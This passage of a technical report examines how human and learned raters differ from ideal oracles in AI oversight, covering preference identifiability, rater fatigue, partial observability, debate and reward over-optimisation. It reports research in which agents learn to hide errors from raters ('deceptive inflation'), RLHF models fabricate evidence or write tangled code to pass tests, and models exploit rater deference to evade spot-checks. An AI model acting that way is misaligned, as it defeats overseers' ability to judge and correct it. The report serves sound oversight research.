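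### What the judge values and where it errs

Even a complete list of a judge's answers would not show which of them were mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that an observer knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and includes any biases. The observer knows the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to recover $R$.

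Suppose two lawyers compare contract drafts and each chooses the one that seems better. Lawyer 1 values accuracy and also thinks a long draft is worth an extra point for thoroughness. Lawyer 2 values only accuracy but overestimates the accuracy of long drafts by one point.

| | Draft X (short) | Draft Y (long) |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 7 | 6.5 |
| Value to Lawyer 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| How it seems to Lawyer 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
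| Value to Lawyer 2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| How it seems to Lawyer 2 | 7 | 7.5 |

Both lawyers choose Y, and they would agree on every other pair of drafts. Judged by their own values, Lawyer 1 has chosen correctly and Lawyer 2 has made a mistake. Training on either lawyer's answers would push the policy towards long drafts, which only Lawyer 1 wants. The developer cannot find out which lawyer is answering by collecting more comparisons.

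Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof is trivial, as they say, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. The reward function could even be the opposite of what the behaviour suggests. For example, a lawyer who wants to harm the client but always picks the option that least serves that aim gives the same answers as a loyal and competent lawyer.

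Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's answers isn't enough to identify what the person values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that lists the person's responses. The explanation that the lawyer values nothing and simply gives these answers is almost as short as that program. The reversed explanation is about as short as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs.

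They also argue that the true explanation is longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

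Researchers have responded by adding assumptions about human rationality. A common one is *noisy rationality*, the assumption behind Bradley–Terry that people err mostly when two options are close in value. This rules out the lawyer who tries to harm the client and always fails, but it treats a consistent bias as a preference. A developer who used it on Lawyer 2 would conclude that Lawyer 2 values length.

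Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that builds particular biases into the model, such as short-sighted planning, and estimates them together with the person's preferences. This can separate biases from preferences when the person's real biases are among those modelled. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and lets a learning algorithm adjust it to fit the person's behaviour. This allows for more kinds of error but still relies on people being roughly rational.

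People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, called *normative assumptions*. One practical way to introduce such an assumption is to ask questions with known answers. The company could plant mistakes in drafts and ask each lawyer which draft is more accurate. If both answer sincerely, Lawyer 1 will choose X and Lawyer 2 will choose Y. To use this result elsewhere, the company must assume that the bias works the same way on drafts whose accuracy it doesn't know.

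The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary, but not that a good one is hard to find. It matters for claim G because an ε-fraction of wrong answers is undefined unless something other than the answers determines which are wrong.

### Differences that no comparison reveals

Suppose the developer accepts the Bradley–Terry model and can collect unlimited comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions would still fit the data and when the remaining uncertainty matters.

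For a policy that gives one answer to each prompt, the ideal solution to the training objective from the start of the report is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined does not affect the probabilities here. Adding 10 points to every draft for one client multiplies all those drafts' weights in this formula by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

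Doubling every score is less harmless because, although the best draft stays the same, the policy concentrates more on high-scoring drafts. Comparisons reveal the scale only if the developer knows how noisy the raters are, since raters agree more often both when the gap between drafts is wider and when they judge more carefully. As with a noisy grader, rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing $\beta$, so the developer can compensate by adjusting $\beta$.

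Tasks with several steps allow another hidden difference. Suppose an AI agent negotiates contracts, and raters compare whole negotiations. One reward function gives 5 points when the parties sign. Another gives 2 points when they agree on a price and 3 when they sign, and takes the 2 back if the talks collapse. Leaving aside any discount for delay, every negotiation has the same total under both. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

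$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi(s)$ is the number of points credited in advance at state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best. If raters also compared separate parts of negotiations, their answers would reveal how the reward divides the points between stages.

Perfectly reliable comparisons between drafts don't reveal how much better one draft is than another. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of these differences, but not their overall scale. Suppose a lawyer is indifferent between draft B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. The value of B is then 70 per cent of the way from the value of C to the value of A.

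Comparisons also provide no information about situations that cannot arise during training. The learned reward can take any value in those situations, and this has no effect until the policy is used somewhere they do arise.

Watching what a lawyer does, without asking for comparisons of the outcomes, leaves even more uncertainty. Suppose the other side accepts the lawyer's aggressive counter-offers half the time. One reward function gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, and another reverses the signs. Both average zero, so a lawyer who acts on the average would make the same choices under either. In a market where the other side accepts 90 per cent of the time, the averages become +0.8 and −0.8, and the two functions lead to opposite choices. Asking the lawyer to compare an accepted offer with a refused one would distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when a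 learner relies on data that reflects only such averages, the average reward it infers for an action can be wrong by any amount wherever a new environment responds differently.

These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how raters make mistakes, but Skalse and colleagues note that real people rarely fit such models exactly. Even a good fit would not prove the model correct. If Lawyer 2's choices were noisy, they could follow the Bradley–Terry curve perfectly, and the score the developer recovered would still include the extra point for length.

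## Where the oracle model misdescribes human raters

An oracle answers a repeated question in the same way, or at least from the same distribution. It has an answer to every question, has access to everything the question is about, and has no memory. The model under review cannot sway it. Human raters violate each of these assumptions, but not every violation undermines the theorems. The debate theorems hold for any function, so any influence on a rater that the protocol can write into the question becomes part of the function's input. Problems come from influences that nobody can write down and from those that the model controls.

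### The same question twice

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers the same questions three times. The 48 questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer first unaided, then after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. The odds they gave to the right answer roughly tripled between the first and third estimates.

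This was an improvement, but a fixed oracle would not have changed its answer. Counting whatever the rater has read as part of the question fixes the model, because the three readings then become three different questions. The debate proofs still apply, but the question is longer, and the limit $l$ on its length now has to cover the reading material too.

Fatigue and mood are harder to write down. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, cite experiments in which people's answers depended on which questions came before, on their order and on incentives. A *stateful oracle* represents this with a hidden state $s$ that each question can change:

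$$a = \mathcal{O}(s,z), \qquad s' = U(s,z)$$

Here $a$ is the answer and $U$ is the rule that updates the state.

Suppose a lawyer misses 2 per cent of bad clauses when fresh and 10 per cent by the end of the contract, with a steady rise in between. A model that drafts the contract can put its bad clause last. If the company shuffles the clauses before the lawyer reads them, the average chance of a miss is 6 per cent wherever the model put the clause. (Shuffling doesn't make the errors independent, since a tired lawyer may miss several flaws in a row.)

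The hidden state can also make a debate reach a different verdict from the procedure it is meant to reproduce. In the full procedure $M$, one lawyer reaches the last clause after 999 others, while in the debate a lawyer sees only the disputed clause and is still fresh. The theorem that the two verdicts agree would therefore need a new proof. The company can avoid this by defining $M$ so that every question goes to a fresh lawyer, in which case the state never changes and the old proof applies.

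Some changes of state are useful. Huang and colleagues describe people sorting texts by topic who could not at first decide how to label a borderline group, such as web pages about basketball shirts when the topic was basketball. After seeing several similar items, they settled on a rule for the whole group. In the formal model, the oracle answers "don't know" to every question in an unfamiliar region. With each new item from that region, the oracle has a chance $\beta$ of an "epiphany", after which it always answers correctly there.

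Huang and colleagues adapted a standard learning algorithm, CAL, which keeps every rule consistent with the answers so far and asks only about items on which those rules disagree. Their version ignores each "don't know" and carries on. If a perfect rule exists and there is one unfamiliar region, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it finds a sufficiently accurate rule after at most

$$M_{\text{CAL}} + \bar M + \frac{3}{\beta}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

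queries. The first term is the bound for an oracle that knows everything from the start. The second bounds the cost of learning within the region that the oracle already understands, and the third covers the wait for an epiphany. With $\delta=0.05$, the wait adds up to 131 queries if $\beta=0.1$ and 657 if $\beta=0.02$. The proof is new, and it relies on the epiphany being permanent. A lawyer who forgets the rule by the following week would need another one.

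People's memories also limit majority voting. The calculation for a stochastic oracle assumed independent answers, but a lawyer who has just passed clause 731 will probably remember doing so when asked again. Eleven independent votes therefore require eleven people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) let each evaluator see a question only once, because a second encounter might have made the evaluator better at judging it.

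### Several lawyers, one label

The labellers who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Two different kinds of group would produce that figure. In the first, everyone shares a view but picks the wrong answer at random 16 per cent of the time. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but a fixed 16 per cent of the group always prefers the answer the rest reject. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$ in both cases.

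Taking the majority label filters out noise when raters disagree by mistake, but when they disagree because they want different things, it discards the same people's wishes every time. A developer cannot tell which has happened from the agreement rate alone, but can from records of who gave each label.

Averaging the raters can also make strong, opposing preferences look like a weak shared one. Suppose 60 per cent of clients prefer short contracts, with a Bradley–Terry gap of 3, and the other 40 per cent prefer long ones just as strongly. Short drafts then win 59 per cent of comparisons, which a reward model with a single score would fit with a gap of only 0.37.

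Raters can also make the same mistakes as each other. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, while the correlation between a verdict and the truth was only 0.49. If the evaluators' errors had been independent given the truth, the correlation between their verdicts would have been about $0.49^2$, or 0.24. They seem to have shared many mistakes, probably in part because they relied on similar checks. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

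The natural repair is to use several oracles, one for each lawyer. A protocol can combine them into a single function $\mathcal{O}(i,z)$, where $i$ says which lawyer answers, so the debate proofs need no change. But the company must now decide how to combine the answers, and the choice can reverse the verdict:

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Whole contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1 | Reject | Pass | Pass | Reject |
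| Lawyer 2 | Pass | Reject | Pass | Reject |
| Lawyer 3 | Pass | Pass | Reject | Reject |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Reject |

A procedure that takes a majority vote on each clause accepts this contract, although all three lawyers would reject it. A stochastic oracle, which picks a lawyer at random for each clause, accepts it with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30 per cent. A procedure that picks one lawyer at the start and puts every question to that lawyer never accepts it. All three procedures are valid choices of $M$, and the debate theorems apply equally to each.

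Learning from comparisons is more sensitive to disagreement. Wang and colleagues proved their guarantee for the Bradley–Terry interface by assuming one known curve that links score gaps to win rates. A mixture of clients who want opposite things does not generally follow such a curve, so the guarantee would need a new proof with a separate score for each type of client.

### Questions with no answer

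An oracle is defined on every string of $l$ bits, including strings that mean nothing to a person. This caused a well-known failure in machine learning in the early 1990s.

Eric Baum had designed an algorithm for training neural networks with membership queries. Baum and Lang tested it on artificial target networks, where a computer could answer any query. Ordinary training, their baseline, got stuck on the larger networks after 150 hours of computing and fitted only 90 per cent of the training data.

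Lang and Baum (1992) then tried the query method on handwritten digits, with people as the oracle. To find the boundary between two classes, a query algorithm can start with a clear 5 and a clear 7, ask about an image halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Ten halvings reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. Each answer leads to an image that is harder to classify than the last. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that people gave very inconsistent answers when shown random-looking blurs midway between two digits, and that the attempt failed. It adds that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

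Angluin and colleagues responded with two new kinds of oracle. The first may answer "don't know" to some questions but answers the rest correctly. The second may answer some questions wrongly and never answers "don't know". In both cases, an adversary picks the affected questions, a repeated question gets the same answer, and the total size of the affected set is at most $L$.

Angluin and colleagues then had to prove the learning theorems again for an oracle that sometimes abstains and for one that sometimes gives wrong answers. They showed that with either oracle, a learner can still efficiently identify rules that combine conditions with "and" and "or" but never "not", such as "the contract has a liability cap and a right to terminate, or it has insurance and a right to terminate", if it can also ask equivalence queries and always gets correct replies to them. But they also constructed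 a class of rules for which the number of queries needed when the oracle gives wrong answers exceeds any polynomial in the number needed when it abstains.

In one version of the abstaining model, the final rule may classify the "don't know" cases either way. This makes sense for digits, because if nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, either label will do. It makes less sense for contracts, because a clause that no lawyer can interpret may still end up in court, where the client will win or lose.

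Another repair is to limit the questions. In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) let the oracle answer wrongly or say "don't care" near the boundary, and assume that the examples the learner must classify never come from there. They extend Baum's algorithm to learn a region bounded by two flat surfaces under these conditions. The assumption is reasonable for handwritten digits, but less so for a policy in training, which may earn high scores from the clauses that lawyers find hardest to judge.

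Debate needs less repair, since its proofs still hold if an answer takes two bits instead of one. But the procedure needs a rule for handling "don't know" answers, and abstentions reduce the robustness that the spot-checking protocols need. In the supply agreements example, the number of passing clauses exceeded the requirement by 200. If lawyers abstain on 300 of the clauses that pass, the verdict depends on how the procedure counts abstentions.

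Raters also need a reason to admit that they don't know. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, an evaluator earned $2 for reporting 50 per cent confidence. Reporting complete certainty earned $9 if the verdict was right and $1 if it was wrong, so an evaluator with no idea could expect $5 on average by guessing and claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged answers of 50 per cent and warn against reading the reported confidence as a true probability.

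### Judging from the log

Even a careful rater can judge only what they can see. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands on a user's computer, while the rater sees a log of the output. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what training rewards when raters see only part of what happened, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In their model, the agent's actions lead to a sequence of states $s$ with true value $G(s)$. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, forms a belief $B(s'\mid o(s))$ about what may have happened, and judges the average value under that belief:

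$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Lang and colleagues show that standard training, with unlimited comparisons, favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

One example is an agent that installs graphics software. It can attempt the installation openly, attempt it with a command that hides any error message, or skip it. Either kind of attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −3 because the user doesn't know about it, and skipping 0. When the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it failed with the error hidden and an 80 per cent chance that the agent skipped it.

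| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt openly | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Attempt and hide errors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Skip | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this rater's judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, the agent learns this unless the rater thinks a silent log is at least two-thirds likely to mean a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The rater scores the learned policy higher than the truly best policy and overestimates its performance by more.

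The second failure is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that proves success and annoys the user. If success with a long log is worth 5 and the other values are as above, the quiet installation is truly best, with an average of 2, but neither a suspicious nor a trusting rater teaches the agent to choose it. A suspicious rater, who thinks a silent log means success only 10 per cent of the time, teaches it to produce the long log. A trusting rater, who thinks a silent log means success 90 per cent of the time, teaches it to skip the installation, because skipping also leaves a silent log, which looks almost as good as success, and avoids the risk of a visible error.

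The main theorem states that if the rater's observations depend only on the state, and the policy that training favours is not truly best (nor the truly best policy one that training favours), then the favoured policy shows at least one of the two failures. The reason is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value to the rater, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it. Then

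$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy. Its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger, so it must have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both.

A rater who sees only the log can still be modelled as an oracle, but its answers are a function of the log. Every debate theorem still holds, but it now guarantees only that the debate matches the verdict of a procedure that never saw the errors. The results about what can be learned from comparisons change. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons made by a rater who sees everything determine the value of each whole sequence up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove a weaker result for a rater with partial sight, even assuming that the developer knows $B$ exactly.

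Suppose a rater who sees a successful installation thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that error-hiding was switched on. If success is worth 6 to the rater with or without hiding, the average is 6. If success is worth 5 without hiding and 15 with it, the average is also 6, so the rater would make the same choices even though the second set of values rewards hiding. In other cases, such as the long log, the rater's comparisons are enough to determine which values the rater holds.

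Lang and colleagues tested the repair on four versions of these examples with a simulated rater. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not determine the right values. With real people, a developer would also have to estimate what each rater believes. Small mistakes in that estimate cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as the comparisons would determine those values if the estimate were exact.

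Debate is a different remedy. An opposing model could show the rater the command that hid the error, but only if the model can see the full record and the agent cannot alter that record.

### Raters and the models they judge

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human judgements, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it better at misleading people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. 35 freelancers and 10 students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes for a program.

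| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues reported that after training, the models were barely more accurate, but people's approval of their answers had risen by between 6 and 14 percentage points. They also reported that the trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

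The percentages in the table are poor evidence about normal training, though the result once looked like direct experimental proof that such training teaches models to mislead their raters. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments and concluded that major bugs, which made the training set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit, may explain much of the result. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

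Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and there is other evidence for it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that human evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent, and it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other forms of misleading language in a shopping benchmark. Unlike Wen and colleagues' experiment, none of this work measures whether people become worse at spotting errors.

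Even if their numbers had held up, a fixed oracle could still have produced them. The evaluators judged new answers, so the whole increase could have come from a policy that had learned to target blind spots that never changed. A developer can distinguish this from a change in the raters by mixing a constant set of old answers into each batch. The raters have changed if their verdicts on the old answers shift, while a rise in errors on only the new answers points to a change in the query distribution.

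Recchia and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that a model's answer can change a person's judgement of the same question. They told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and its answers were right 75 per cent of the time. Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Their confidence in its wrong answers rose further after they did research to check them. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, and took this as support. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, which did not help overall. The two groups answered 73 and 74 per cent of questions correctly, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave.

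Recchia and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they didn't consult the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

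Deference to the model would undermine a spot-check. If a lawyer recognises 60 per cent of bad clauses and accepts the model's answer on the rest, a model that gives false answers only on the other 40 per cent will pass every check, however many clauses the company samples. The proof for the spot-checking protocol assumes that the overseer's answer doesn't depend on the model's, and no choice of ε can compensate when that assumption fails.

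The company can restore the assumption by hiding the model's answer until the lawyer has given a verdict, and by letting the lawyer answer "don't know". Hiding the answer may not be enough, because the lawyer may guess that a model submitting a contract has presumably marked every clause as acceptable. Recchia and colleagues warn that merely expecting a certain answer could bias a judge. Planting some bad clauses in each batch would make the lawyer's guess less reliable.

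The participants in this experiment were not experts, and GPT-4 is an old model. Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates, and they say their results are only weak evidence about how well stronger protocols would work.

### People used as oracles

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried to make people behave more like oracles. Its experiments on *factored cognition* tested whether a group could do complex work if each person handled one small piece and knew little about the rest. In one experiment, participants judged arguments about film reviews. Each person saw a single step without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some bad arguments because one step looked implausible on its own. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for short arguments.

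Removing people's memories in this way gives the theorems the kind of judge they assume. Nobody gets tired from reviewing 1,000 clauses, and no earlier answer influences a later one. But every question must then contain all the context needed to answer it. "The supplier's liability for Losses is limited to the Fee" is harmless or disastrous depending on how another clause defines "Losses", so a rater who hasn't read the whole contract has to be given that definition.

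If each clause depends on five others, a self-contained question must include six clauses, and someone must first work out which five matter. Competing models can help, since a critic that notices a clash can show the lawyer the two clauses involved. With a single model, the procedure must include another way to find the connections or use longer questions.

Modelling lawyers as a stateful oracle would account for what they learn between queries, but the verifier would then lose the ability to start again. Angluin and colleagues describe a related problem that Dean and colleagues studied, in which a robot with unreliable sensors maps its surroundings. The robot has to move between observations and cannot reset, so it cannot repeat a measurement in the same place. Dean and colleagues needed a new algorithm and a special condition on the environment. The verifier can avoid this problem with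 the model under review by returning it to an earlier state, but it cannot do the same with lawyers.

### What the idealisation is still good for

Lang and colleagues accept that their rater is unrealistic. They assume a single person with fixed values and an unchanging mood, who errs only in the way that Bradley–Terry describes. They mention work by Kausik and colleagues on raters with a hidden emotional state. They defend their assumption as optimistic, since they expect problems with real people to be at least as bad.

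That defence works for proofs of failure, but a proof that debate succeeds with an ideal judge needs a different one, because the result might not hold with a worse judge. The best available defence is that designers can learn from these proofs which properties matter, and can arrange some of them. A company can send each question to a fresh lawyer, shuffle the order, hide the model's answer and pay people fairly for admitting ignorance. Without a proof that uses each property, the company would find it hard to know which of these precautions were worth paying for.

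The history of query learning gives this view some support. After people failed to classify the blurs that query algorithms invented, Angluin, Blum and their colleagues identified the assumption that had failed and proved new theorems without it. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues later analysed picks its questions from a natural stream of examples, so it doesn't have to invent any. This solution doesn't fully carry over to training a policy, because the policy writes the items that people judge.

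The precautions can also conflict. A fresh lawyer is alert but lacks context, and supplying the context makes the question longer. Hiding the model's answer stops the lawyer from deferring to it but probably leads to more abstentions, which reduce the robustness that spot-checks rely on. Theorists have mostly corrected one assumption at a time, but a real lawyer can be tired, uncertain and inclined to trust the model at the same time.

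An idealisation that is wrong about fatigue may still be a good guide, because once the clauses are in random order, the lawyer's lapses are unrelated to the model's objective. Deference is more dangerous because a model that can predict when lawyers will defer can limit its false answers to those questions. Even a small departure from the ideal judge may then determine the outcome.

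## Where the oracle model misdescribes learned raters

A developer who trained a reward model in-house has all its weights, so they don't have to treat it as an oracle. Most training code still treats it as one by default, because computing the policy gradient requires only a score from the reward model.

### Following the gradient

Image generators show most clearly what a developer gives up by using only the scores. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, worked with a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps. Pixels vary continuously, unlike the tokens of a text, so the chain rule applies all the way from the score back to the generator's parameters. One training step goes as follows:

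1. The generator turns noise and a prompt into an image.
2. The reward model scores the image, and the code computes how the score would change with each pixel. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, this gives 786,432 numbers, where an oracle would return one.
3. The code carries these derivatives back through the denoising steps and adjusts the generator's parameters to raise the score.

With a reward model that rates the beauty of images from 1 to 10, this method raised scores more than 200 times as fast as reinforcement learning. Following the derivatives back through only the last few of the 50 steps worked better than following them through all 50, because gradients can grow out of control over a long chain. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) credits gradient methods with a clear advantage in speed and often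 in final performance.

The faster method also exploited the reward model's flaws sooner. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. Clark and colleagues see some use in this, since a developer has to find the flaws in a reward before fixing them.

Even the owners of some automatic graders cannot get gradients from them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the example of a physical simulation. To use gradients, a developer must first train a differentiable imitation of the grader, which takes data and may be hard to do well.

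Gradient access also changes how much a learner can find out from each query. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 features of a contract. A learner that sees only scores needs about 1,000 queries to find the weights, but a single gradient reveals all of them. The gradient would not help the learner find one exceptional clause among $2^{100}$, because the score is flat everywhere else.

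### Looking inside a reward model

A developer who has a reward model's weights can also try to work out from them what the model responds to. This is worth trying because someone can plant hidden behaviour that no efficient query-based test will detect. But it is difficult because a neural network represents a text as long lists of numbers, and each number mixes many properties of the text.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these properties. It rewrites each list $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of *features* $f_i$:

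$$h \approx \sum_i a_i f_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such a dictionary into the reward model, so developers can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) searches an existing reward model for safety-related features, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then uses those features to corrupt or clean up preference data.

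*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a reward signal to pick out features related to reasoning, but its results are less clear-cut. The features' average activation differed by only about 0.1 between the two classes of example, and the differences were spread across many features. One feature responded to mathematical symbols. Another responded to words such as "think" and "must", but also to common function words, so its meaning was unclear. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the reasoning.

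Even a perfect list of a reward model's features would not establish what the raters wanted. Of the two lawyers described earlier, one favours long drafts out of preference and the other by mistake. A reward model trained on either lawyer's choices might contain a feature for length that raises the score. The developer could then see that the model rewards length, which a single score would not show, but would still have to decide whether longer drafts should score higher.

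### Over-optimisation

When a policy trains against a reward model for long enough, *over-optimisation* can occur, where its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Lambert describes this as the recurring pattern in training runs on human feedback, with the training reward climbing steadily while results on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

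They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Picking the best of $n$ moves the output away from the original policy by a KL divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score closely followed these two formulas:

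$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

To see where a best-of-n curve peaks, set its derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

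| Drafts sampled, $n$ | KL | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

A company with these constants should stop at about 147 drafts. Choosing from 60,000 would cost about 400 times as much and produce a worse contract, and choosing from 24 million would be no better than taking the first draft.

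For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar effect, so a developer can learn little about a safe limit for one method from a safe limit for the other.

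Their results also cast doubt on the KL penalty in the standard training objective. In their experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the original policy, the gold score was about the same with or without it. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

The experiment's averages hide faults in the gold model, as one question shows. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy picked "A sponge" from the policy's first 10 answers, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The proxy's pick from 100 answers was about a tornado and scored −0.34, while its pick from 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole above the sponge, and the measured curves leave out any harm such faults would do.

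### Why random errors cannot explain the fall

Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ equals the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, where both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected quality of an answer that scores $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat x$$

If quality and noise vary equally, on average half of any rise in score is a rise in quality. A higher score therefore always means a better answer on average, so the gold curve could never turn downwards. Similarly, constant error rates in a yes-or-no grader shorten the average update without changing its direction.

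Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to errors that depend on the answer. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then keep rewarding extra length when it no longer helps, in answers far longer than any in its training data.

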